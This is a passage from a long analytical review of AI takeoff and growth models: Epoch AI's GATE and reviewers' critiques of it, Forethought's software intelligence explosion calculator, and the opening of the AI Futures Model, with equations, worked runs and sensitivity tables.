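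The list of tasks is also fixed, so people whose work is automated can only move to the remaining tasks, and eventually none remain. Some economists expect AI to lead to new kinds of jobs, as happened when machines took over farm work. GATE also uses the same $\rho$ for every pair of tasks and never changes it, although some kinds of work surely replace each other more easily than others.

In GATE, further training has no benefit once AI can do every task in the model, so the planner cuts training compute to zero. Real developers would probably continue training, because an AI much more capable than people could do valuable work that no person can do now. Epoch AI therefore advises against relying on GATE for the period around full automation or after it.

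## What GATE predicts and how reviewers answered

With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, nearly eight times its usual rate of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It becomes explosive, passing 30% a year, when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and "far too aggressive to be plausible".

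The launch post, *GATE*, puts growth during the period of automation at 2 to 20 times the historical average, or about 6% to 60% a year. In the model, even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Erdil, who started the project, as saying he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, because he expects longer timelines and has doubts about the model itself.

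### Why bottlenecks slow growth so little

Economists who doubt explosive growth often point to the Baumol effect. When some kinds of work become much more productive, the others take up a growing share of the economy and slow its overall growth. In GATE the substitution parameter $\rho$ controls this effect, and Potlogea and Ho expected it to matter more than it did. Even with values of $\rho$ that made the effect much stronger, there was usually still a large acceleration in growth within the first five years.

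They then switched on all three add-ons, setting the R&D wedge to 10, having investors assign a 50% chance to AI never being able to do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it being able to do them all, and stopping people from changing tasks. When AI had automated 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

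GATE's formula for effective labour helps explain this. The table shows how much effective labour rises when the share of tasks automated goes from 10% to 40%, assuming unlimited AI labour on those tasks.

| Substitution parameter | People move to other tasks | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (default) | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| −5 (harshest in Epoch AI's range) | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |

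If workers can move to the tasks that remain, automation yields a large gain even with the harshest bottleneck. If they can't, the gain depends heavily on $\rho$. Potlogea and Ho's run with all the add-ons kept $\rho$ at its default, so it didn't combine immobile workers with severe bottlenecks. With both, automating another 30% of tasks would raise effective labour by only about 8% in total, which is far too little to produce 12% growth in a single year without another source of growth.

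The growth explosion near full automation is much harder to avoid, but mainly because of GATE's assumptions. Once AI can do every task, human work no longer limits output, whatever the value of $\rho$.

A related objection is that GATE has a single consumer product, so its households can't get tired of one thing and spend their money on another, as people did when farming became enormously more productive. They wanted only so much more food, and farming shrank to a small share of rich economies. The technical paper, *GATE*, acknowledges this simplification. It matters less than it first appears to, since bottlenecks between tasks have much the same effect as bottlenecks between products. But GATE can't represent a lasting preference for things made or done by people, such as live concerts, and that preference could slow growth even after AI could do the work.

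### Twenty-five trillion dollars

In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. (The launch post gives 20%.) This is about 80 times the total that the world was spending at the start of the simulation, which Epoch AI estimates in its documentation at about $200 billion a year on AI computing, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research.

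Actual spending was far below that. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest plans of 2025, was a $500 billion commitment. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* described single data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. At $25 billion each, the planner could have paid for a thousand of them in one year. If total AI investment had quadrupled every year from 2024, as fast as Anthropic's spending on computation was growing in late 2026, it would have reached $1.2 trillion in 2025 and $4.9 trillion in 2026. That growth rate is surely too high for the whole industry, and even so, the 2025 total would be only about a twentieth of the planner's.

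Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If the planner can bring full automation forward by a year by spending more now, the benefit is worth up to $50 trillion when it arrives. At GATE's 5% discount rate, that is about $25 trillion today if full automation is 14 years away.

Adding the R&D wedge, which represents copying by competitors, barely changes the investment GATE predicts for 2025, so copying isn't the main reason real investors spend far less. Adding investors' doubts about full automation as well lowers predicted investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or $16.5 trillion, which is still more than 50 times what the world was spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons, including expected regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and people's tendency to follow the crowd. They also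 accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

### What the missing investment means for growth

Low investment undermines GATE's growth dates, because the 23% growth predicted for 2027 depends on an enormous building programme in 2025 and 2026 that never happened. Low investment alone doesn't refute the model, because its planner isn't meant to imitate real investors.

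The link between automation and growth also depends on that programme. In GATE's production function, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% makes the economy about 1.9 times as large, if AI labour is plentiful and capital keeps pace. This adds 24% a year if spread over three years, 6.6% over ten and 3.2% over twenty. Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated therefore depends on very fast automation, which is partly a result of the planner's spending.

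The problem is deeper if investors are right to hold back, because whatever makes automation too costly, or leaves them too little of its value, would probably also reduce growth. If they are wrong, the growth results could still hold, but with later dates. The gap in investment is consistent with either case. GATE gives decent support to the claim that growth would be very fast *if* AI took over most work within a decade or so, but little reason to expect that AI will.

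Potlogea and Ho go somewhat further, recommending optimism about growth but with only moderate confidence. They think anyone who puts the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated. They consider the confident scepticism common among economists especially hard to defend, because GATE is a standard economic model with AI added and it usually produces a large acceleration.

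This is a good argument against someone who accepts near-total automation but expects ordinary growth. It is much weaker against someone who doubts that AI will automate nearly everything, because GATE assumes by default that it will. Potlogea and Ho are also somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides, but errors in opposite directions needn't cancel out.

The forecasts Cunningham collected differ largely on this assumption. In twelve of the fourteen, AI contributes less than 3 percentage points a year. The exceptions are GATE and a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates everything within 20 years and growth reaches 18%. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects that within ten years AI will affect 4.6% of tasks and raise productivity by at most 0.71% in total.

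GATE and Acemoglu disagree about how much output AI adds per task, as well as how many tasks it affects. If AI took over 4.6% of tasks in GATE, output would rise by about 8% with capital held fixed, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu assumes that AI makes the affected work 27% cheaper on average, while GATE lets the supply of AI labour grow almost without limit.

### Greenblatt's case that GATE is too slow

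Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours on a review that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE handled the economics of building chip factories better than earlier models. But even GATE's 95th-percentile settings gave a much slower takeoff than his median expectation.

GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027 but can still seem too slow, because its economy accelerates early while its AI improves more gradually and then stops at the human level. Greenblatt cares most about what happens when AI becomes faster or more capable than any human researcher. Such AI might speed up the construction of chip factories, or even find a way to make computers without them. In GATE, more compute adds more AI workers, but none of them can do anything that no person can. Greenblatt called the assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman performance.

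Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE divides compute between training AI and running it, with no separate share for research experiments. He believed developers were already using more compute for research than for training or for useful work. Including experiments in the model wouldn't necessarily make takeoff faster, since a shortage of chips for testing ideas could limit software progress.

Greenblatt suspected that no combination of settings would express his view, but he wasn't sure. The website didn't clearly show when a simulation was running, and one simulation never finished. He couldn't tell which inputs made GATE predict a slower takeoff than other models, and he asked for ready-made settings closer to the views of people who expect a fast takeoff.

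Epoch AI largely accepts the main objection, since it advises against relying on GATE near or after full automation. Potlogea and Ho also accept that GATE can't show a software intelligence explosion without also showing absurdly fast economic growth.

In GATE's equation for software research, algorithms start out improving by 70% a year. Making them 100 times as efficient within a year would require that rate to rise almost sevenfold. With the default exponent of 0.14 on research spending, that increase would take about 700,000 times the budget, or roughly 30 times the world's annual output. This leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise the cost further.

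The exponent is one of GATE's parameters, and Epoch AI considers values up to 1. With an exponent of 1, hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for the same improvement, even allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A user could therefore partly imitate very fast software progress. But the progress would still come from spending, and the better AI wouldn't speed up the next round of research.

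### Golub on fixed settings and missing policies

The economist Ben Golub was much more positive in a second review that Epoch AI published. Golub thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal and praised it for treating improvements in software and hardware differently.

Golub mainly criticised GATE for keeping $\rho$ constant. AI that starts with routine work may make experienced professionals more valuable, but later AI could supervise or replace them. AI would then compete with human work instead of complementing it. The technical paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves it for later versions. Keeping $\rho$ constant could matter a great deal, since changing it from −0.65 to −2 in the table above reduces the gain in effective labour from 180% to about 80%.

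Golub also wanted GATE to include taxes and subsidies, which he thought would be easy to add. Companies may invest too little because competitors copy their ideas, or too much because each hopes to win the whole market. They also ignore some of the harm that AI could do, such as helping people make weapons. Golub therefore doubted that society invests too little in AI research, which weakens the case for spending $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho agree that these possible harms count against their conclusion, but GATE doesn't include them.

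The technical paper presents chip taxes and limits on large training runs as policies that researchers could explore. Neither is among the documented parameters. The R&D wedge can represent weaker research incentives, but a user studying a chip tax would have to approximate it by making chips more expensive in some other way.

Golub's last main point concerned the cost of running AI. In GATE, a larger training run makes an AI worker cheaper or leaves the cost unchanged, but real developers usually charge more per word for their largest models. Golub suggested that a larger model might need fewer steps to solve a problem, and asked Epoch AI to spell out the reasoning. The documentation partly answers this by explaining that GATE's minimum costs assume developers use extra training to make an AI as cheap as possible to run. That is a real technique, but it doesn't prove that the hardest work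 will become cheap in the way GATE assumes.

### Two economists try the playground

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Seth Benzell estimated that people could do perhaps a quarter of all work remotely, without new machines. AI would have to take over practically all of that work within two years to bring growth near 20%, because companies couldn't rebuild factories and mines that quickly. This is a strong argument against 20% growth in 2027, but a weaker one against such growth in the 2030s, when companies would have had time to build.

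When Andrey Fradkin lowered GATE's FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the boom came in 2028 instead of 2027. Fradkin found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could change the result, but a delay of one year is small. Benzell's test is more troubling, because growth still reached 10% around 2030 with the training requirement for AGI at its maximum of $10^{41}$ FLOP. He thought a useful model should also be able to show a future without a takeoff.

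A user can prevent a lasting takeoff by using the add-on for investors' beliefs to lower the maximum share of tasks that AI can ever do, an option the two didn't discuss. Epoch AI says the results stay similar if the maximum is high enough. But with a maximum of 30%, output with the same capital could rise by only about half before automation stopped. Making AGI as hard to train as the playground allows apparently doesn't prevent a lasting takeoff.

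Benzell objected to using the same value of $\rho$ for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. He advised users to choose a low value, because the few tasks that nothing can replace hold back an economy. Fradkin added that automating a task doesn't always save much work. For example, software writes the transcripts for his and Benzell's podcast, but without it they would probably not have transcripts.

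Benzell's biggest complaint was that GATE bases all investment on the preferences of a single household. If AI takes over most work, income will move from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a very different share of it. Governments can also change investment by borrowing or by funding a national AI project. A year before the episode, Benzell had advised Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate.

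This would have been a practical answer to the $25 trillion problem, because users could have entered a realistic amount of investment and seen how much growth GATE still predicted. It would also have given up GATE's main advance over the Full Takeoff Model. The documentation lists no setting for entering investment. The technical paper suggests that researchers adjust GATE's other parameters until it matches current spending on compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI's impact report still described fitting the model to real-world data as further work.

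Accounting for some of the podcast's other criticisms would slow the growth GATE predicts, and accounting for others would speed it up. In reality, several companies train similar AI systems, while GATE's planner never pays for the same work twice. To account for this, Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five, though he thought this might delay AI by only a year. But AI in GATE also can't improve a machine that already works without people, or make a factory's heating more efficient. Fradkin said the model wasn't optimistic enough in this respect.

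The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for leaving out legal, regulatory and social obstacles. It raises the concern that without them, GATE can't show what to expect if there is no takeoff, which may be what policymakers most need to know. Epoch AI's technical paper mentions rules that reserve some jobs for people as a possible addition to the model. Benzell similarly wanted a control for how much governments speed up or slow down AI. He concluded that GATE wasn't yet a practical tool for planning, while Fradkin valued it mostly for helping economists and technologists talk to each other.

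### Later uses and the missing playground

Researchers have since cited GATE mainly as an example of very fast growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it, along with Davidson's model and others, as a reference point for the most extreme of its three scenarios, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. That scenario is closer to GATE's run with all the add-ons than to its default run.

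Korinek and colleagues base their calculations on a separate model with its own interactive website. It includes wages and unemployment, which GATE lacks, but not compute as a separate input. It covers only the years to 2030, largely because it doesn't allow for rapid advances in robotics. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so one scenario's resemblance to a GATE run is weak evidence that either is likely.

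*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents GATE as a way to connect forecasts of AI's abilities with their economic effects. It overstates what GATE does by saying that the model estimates how long AI takes to spread through the economy. Potlogea and Ho list the slow spread of technology among the things GATE doesn't explicitly model.

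When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it promised to soon publish a detailed technical study of the model's predictions. Potlogea and Ho's article followed in June but reported only a few runs. As of late November 2026, the sensitivity analysis was still only planned.

By then, the playground had also disappeared from the documentation. In an earlier version, Epoch AI invited readers to change the settings and watch the results. The late November version accompanies only the technical paper. In it, Epoch AI still thanks the people who built the "interactive sandbox" in the acknowledgements but doesn't explain why the playground was removed.

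## Forethought's three-parameter calculator of software-driven progress

Forethought's calculator starts on the day AI takes over all the work of AI researchers, a point the Full Takeoff Model and GATE reach only near the end of their simulations. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed and only software changes. Davidson and Houlden (2025) describe the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and readers can enter their own inputs on a companion website.

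In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software, the better software does research faster, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates this loop from other feedback loops in AI development. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) attributes the special interest in this kind of explosion to its speed and to the difficulty of governing it, compared with an explosion in which companies must first build more hardware. A software intelligence explosion is practically impossible in GATE.

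"Software" here means every source of AI progress except compute, including training data and methods that let an AI think for longer. Full automation also needs a precise definition, because replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI would change little. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AIs replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

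### The rule for each doubling

The model uses the same research law as the Full Takeoff Model, with an input that combines cognitive labour $L$ and the compute for experiments $C$:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta \, S^{-\phi} \left(L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Once AI does all the research, $L$ grows in proportion to software, $S$, while $C$ stays fixed. The time $D$ that each doubling takes then follows from the time the previous one took:

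$$D_{i+1} = D_i \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r_i} - 1\right)}, \qquad p = \alpha\lambda, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\phi}$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, as in the Full Takeoff Model, but here $r$ measures only the returns to cognitive labour because the chips don't change.

If $r$ stayed at a constant value above 1, software would become infinitely good in finite time. To prevent this, the four-line simulation subtracts the same small amount from $r$ after every doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

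| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The fourth input matters much less than the others, which is why the model has only three main parameters. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden count each tenfold increase as one year of AI progress.

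To convert doublings into years, the calculator also assumes that software had recently doubled every three months and accounted for half of all AI progress. A doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, so it comes faster than a doubling of training efficiency, which takes eight or nine months by Epoch AI's measurements. Under these assumptions, one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. A footnote to the paper uses four doublings a year for the distance to the limit, but then no run could exceed eight years of progress, and many do.

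### One run with the median inputs

With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes an eighth of three months, or about 11 days. The exponent for the next doubling is $0.3 \times (1/1.2 - 1) = -0.05$, so that doubling is about 3% shorter. The limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, so $r$ falls by 0.014 with each doubling. Repeating these steps gives the following run.

| Doublings so far | $r$ | Next doubling (days) | Months since full automation | Years of AI progress |
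|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 4 |

After twelve months, software has doubled about 35 times, which is 4.4 years of AI progress in one year.

Most of the "explosion" at the median comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress, and surprisingly little from the feedback loop. If software progress stayed eight times as fast as before, it would still give four years of overall progress. In the run, it speeds up to nearly 11 times the old pace after five months, then slows as $r$ falls below 1.

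The next table moves one input at a time to either end of its range and keeps the others at their medians.

| Input changed | Years of progress in the first year, low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns to software research | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour | 4.3 | 4.5 |

High returns produce ten years of progress in a year, and with $r = 3.6$ software reaches its limit in about eight months. Even the largest speed-up doesn't produce that much progress in a year on its own, because software gets harder to improve long before then.

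### Where the ranges come from

Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up mainly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, the researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which implies software progress 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, the software figure came to 28. The research law gives about 15, the product of two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only $30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$, because they get in each other's way, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by $30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$. Davidson and Houlden set the median at 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest discoveries.

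The returns to research start from a measurement and then go through five adjustments.

| Step | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
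| Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

The first row rests on data about how many researchers it took to make image recognition more efficient. The adjustments rest on weaker evidence, and several are each large enough to move $r$ across the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version that ignores gains in capability and counts only the cost of running AI. It gives an $r$ between 1 and 2, so the estimate doesn't depend entirely on the second row.

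One of the two parts of the distance to the limits is the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people. A human brain performs roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP by the time a person has grown up and learned a profession. If training the first fully automated researcher takes $10^{28}$ FLOP, AI has about four orders of magnitude to gain before it learns as efficiently as a person. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six.

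The second part is how far learning could improve beyond the brain. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research, and can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden guessed a factor for each such limitation. Multiplied together, the factors give a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

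### Three years in one, or ten

The main results come from a Monte Carlo analysis of all four inputs.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20% and advise against trusting more than one digit. For scale, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after ChatGPT. Using a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden estimate that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million AIs that are much more capable and think four times as fast.

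Lukas Finnveden used the website to work out why the numbers come out this way, and explained it in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the LessWrong version of the paper. If $r$ stays at 1, fitting three years of progress into one requires a speed-up of at least 6. The chance of a speed-up that large is slightly better than even, and so is the chance that $r$ is above 1. The limits are usually too far away to matter.

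The ten-year result differs because it depends on both $r$ and the limit. When Finnveden removed the limit, the probability rose to about 60%, roughly the chance that $r$ starts above 1. When he instead set $r$ to 3.6, it was again about 60%, the chance that the limit is more than ten years away. Both conditions must hold, which gives a probability of $0.6 \times 0.6$, or about a third, but the gradual fall in $r$ reduces this to less than a fifth.

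Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year without a new paradigm. This follows from their inputs, which put the limits at most 16 years of progress away, so the conclusion is only as reliable as their guess about those limits.

### What the model leaves out

The Forethought calculator is small enough that anyone with a spreadsheet can rebuild it and follow each input to the result. Scott Alexander couldn't do this kind of check with the Full Takeoff Model.

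However, the model leaves out the economy, investors, and the date when full automation arrives. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have built or to check that it is safe. Users can't add a government intervention after two months, for example.

The calculator holds compute fixed, although compute would probably grow during the year in question. Davidson estimated on LessWrong that growth at the usual rate would add half a year of progress directly, and perhaps a full year when its effect on software research is included. Users can imitate a doubling of compute by doubling the initial speed-up.

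The sudden start is another simplification, since AI would presumably speed up research long before it could do all of it. In a variant of the model, the boost starts at 10% and grows over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, because Davidson and Houlden also changed the inputs. They had originally lowered $r$ and the distance to the limits to account for the many easy discoveries that weaker AI would already have made. For the variant they raised both again, with a median $r$ of 1.7 instead of 1.2. Davidson said that with unchanged inputs, the gradual start makes takeoff slower.

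A second variant, which accounts for the time it takes to train each new AI, gives nearly the same results. In this variant, each time the pace of software progress doubles, developers must use one doubling of that progress to make training twice as fast.

### Guesses in, percentages out

One critic on LessWrong called the model "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Davidson and Houlden guessed, for example, that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The critic asked why the gain couldn't be 300-fold or three-million-fold, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it.

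Davidson replied that the model was very simple and that the paper was long only because it looked at each input from several angles. But he agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation. The figures came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess.

The critic then clarified that the problem was the appearance of rigour. Most readers would not spend hours on the paper and would assume that a 40-page forecast with a Monte Carlo analysis contained strong evidence about the size of the explosion. Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper forecasts and added warnings about guesswork. He defended the simulation itself, saying that without it he would know less about what his guesses implied and others couldn't try their own.

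The objection is much stronger against the ten-year result than against the three-year one. Davidson tested this by raising the possible gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in a year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

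Other commenters questioned treating a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, since a superhuman researcher might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would. Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress. His inputs imply that ten times as much training compute makes research four times as fast, while a separate estimate from surveys gave only 2.2 times. Another commenter argued that much past progress came from using up the text on the internet, a gain that AI researchers can't repeat. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

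### How much do experiments hold research back?

The calculator accounts for scarce compute only through the values chosen for its parameters. Its research law fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less efficiently. If the true elasticity is lower, the number of experiments the chips can run eventually limits progress, and the website has no input for this limit.

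Even within the same law, the correction for scarce compute could be much larger. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article from Epoch AI, gives compute two thirds of the weight in research. It takes growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for research output, so the returns to labour alone are

$$r = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1.1}{\frac{2}{3} \times 1.3 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.85} \approx 0.3$$

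This is below the bottom of the calculator's range, where a year of software research gives no more than a year of ordinary progress.

Davidson and Houlden had lowered $r$ only from 4 to 3 for the same problem. They argued that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of chips, so researchers can't run more of these experiments than before, but software has still improved. The disagreement is about which experiments matter, and past data can't easily settle it because labour and compute grew together. To test this directly, Epoch AI's article proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

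By 2026, the debate had moved to algorithms that help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have. But they also ignored the possibility that a few scale-dependent inventions, such as the transformer, produced much of the gain. AI researchers with small budgets for experiments might never notice that such an idea works.

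In Forethought's podcast, James Tillman also doubts the estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain. Part of the estimate extrapolates a scaling law for language models, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

Davidson has become somewhat more confident in an explosion. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by more than Davidson had expected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls this strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate on fixed compute. This finding also makes the calculator's sudden start less realistic, since part of the initial speed-up has already happened.

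Davidson and Houlden continued the work with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek in a 2026 paper on when automated research leads to explosive growth. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), it is still an open problem how to measure the returns to research when research inputs don't grow steadily. The calculator needs an estimate of those returns because its research labour grows 900-fold overnight.

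## The AI Futures Model and the smaller model METR built in answer

The AI Futures Model covers the years of partial automation that Forethought's calculator skips, and continues to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, published it at aifuturesmodel.com at the end of December 2025. It simulates software research at one leading AI company, whose chips and staff grow along preset paths. The model leaves out the wider economy, so AI can't help pay for its own growth as it does in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE.

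Those two older tools base their requirement for full automation on biological anchors. In the AI Futures Project's launch post, *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues argue that by 2025 AIs' performance on tests was better evidence.

### How task length becomes a compute requirement

The AI Futures Model uses a test from METR, which times skilled people on coding tasks and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. This horizon had been doubling every few months. The simplest way to forecast when AI can take over all coding is to guess how long the horizon must be by then and extend the trend until it reaches that length.

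The AI Futures Model adds a step because the trend could change if companies bought chips more slowly or if AI sped up research. It first calculates how effective compute would have grown with people doing all the research, which links each measured time horizon to an amount of effective compute instead of a date. It then extends that link to the horizon needed for full coding automation to estimate the effective compute required. The model uses time horizons only to get this number, which the team said biological anchors could have supplied instead.

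A user must also decide whether each doubling of the horizon is as hard as the last. The group argues that doublings should get easier, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite. For a simplified calculation of how much this choice matters, suppose that AI can do half-hour tasks, effective compute grows steadily, and the next doubling takes 5.5 months, the group's median estimate at release. A working year is 2,000 hours.

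| Horizon needed for full coding automation | Doublings | Time at a constant pace | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 14 | 6.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 125 years | 19 | 8.7 years | 4.0 years |

At release, Kokotajlo's median for the required horizon was three years and Lifland's was 125 years. This difference shifts the forecast by about six months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and by two and a half years if the doubling time stays constant.

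The evidence can't settle either number. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so even a three-year horizon is hundreds of times longer than anything METR has measured. One reader asked whether such a horizon would mean an AI that could replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that needed much less feedback. The same reader thought both horizons were far longer than coding automation requires, and Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years.

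Another reader doubted that effective compute belongs on the horizontal axis, because progress in computer chips fit a straight line better when plotted against time than against investment. A forecaster in 1990 who corrected for investment might therefore have done worse. Evidence from a wider range of technologies slightly favours the group's approach. In a 2013 study of 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production predicted falling costs a little better than time did.

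### From coding to research taste

The program divides progress into stages at the following milestones, although the same equations apply throughout.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and do all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
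| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice their lead over the median professional |

In the first stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Two facts fix the curve's position: how much AI speeds up coding today, and the requirement for an Automated Coder. The program then combines people and AIs with a CES function,

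$$L_c = \left(\int_0^1 \left(H_i + \eta_i A_i\right)^{\rho_c} di\right)^{1/\rho_c}$$

where $H_i$ is the number of people on coding task $i$ and $A_i$ is the compute that runs AI coders on it. The efficiency $\eta_i$ is zero until AI can do the task and then keeps rising. The substitution parameter $\rho_c$ is −2 by default, a much tighter bottleneck than in GATE. If AI did half of the tasks with unlimited labour, total coding labour would rise 2.8-fold. The program takes roughly the square root of this as a parallelisation penalty, so the effective gain is about 1.7-fold.

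Coders need chips to run their experiments on. The rate at which the company completes experiments is

$$X = \left(a\,\tilde C^{\rho_x} + (1-a)\,\tilde L^{\rho_x}\right)^{1/\rho_x}$$

where $\tilde L$ is the adjusted coding labour, $\tilde C$ is the compute for experiments raised to the power 0.65, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The median $\rho_x$ is about −0.155. Since this is below zero, even infinitely many coders could speed up research only so far before the company ran short of chips. The group's 90% range for this maximum runs from 2 times the usual pace to 201 times, so the model contains very little knowledge of how tight the most important bottleneck is.

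The second stage concerns research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI's taste improves as a power of effective compute. The company's overall taste, $T$, is the average across its researchers after AIs have replaced everyone they outperform. It rises slowly while AIs replace only the weakest researchers, and quickly once everyone relies on the AIs' judgement.

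Progress then depends on taste multiplied by the rate of experiments:

$$\dot S = S^{1-\beta}\, T X, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}}\, S$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, $C_{\text{train}}$ is training compute and $E$ is effective compute. Dividing the first equation by $S$ gives the research law of the older simulators, with $\beta$ in place of $\phi$.

The group had no direct measurements of how fast AI's taste improves, so it looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. A reader objected that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, a smarter AI still needs many new experiments to keep its taste current, and the model makes taste too easy to acquire.

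### When taste alone is enough

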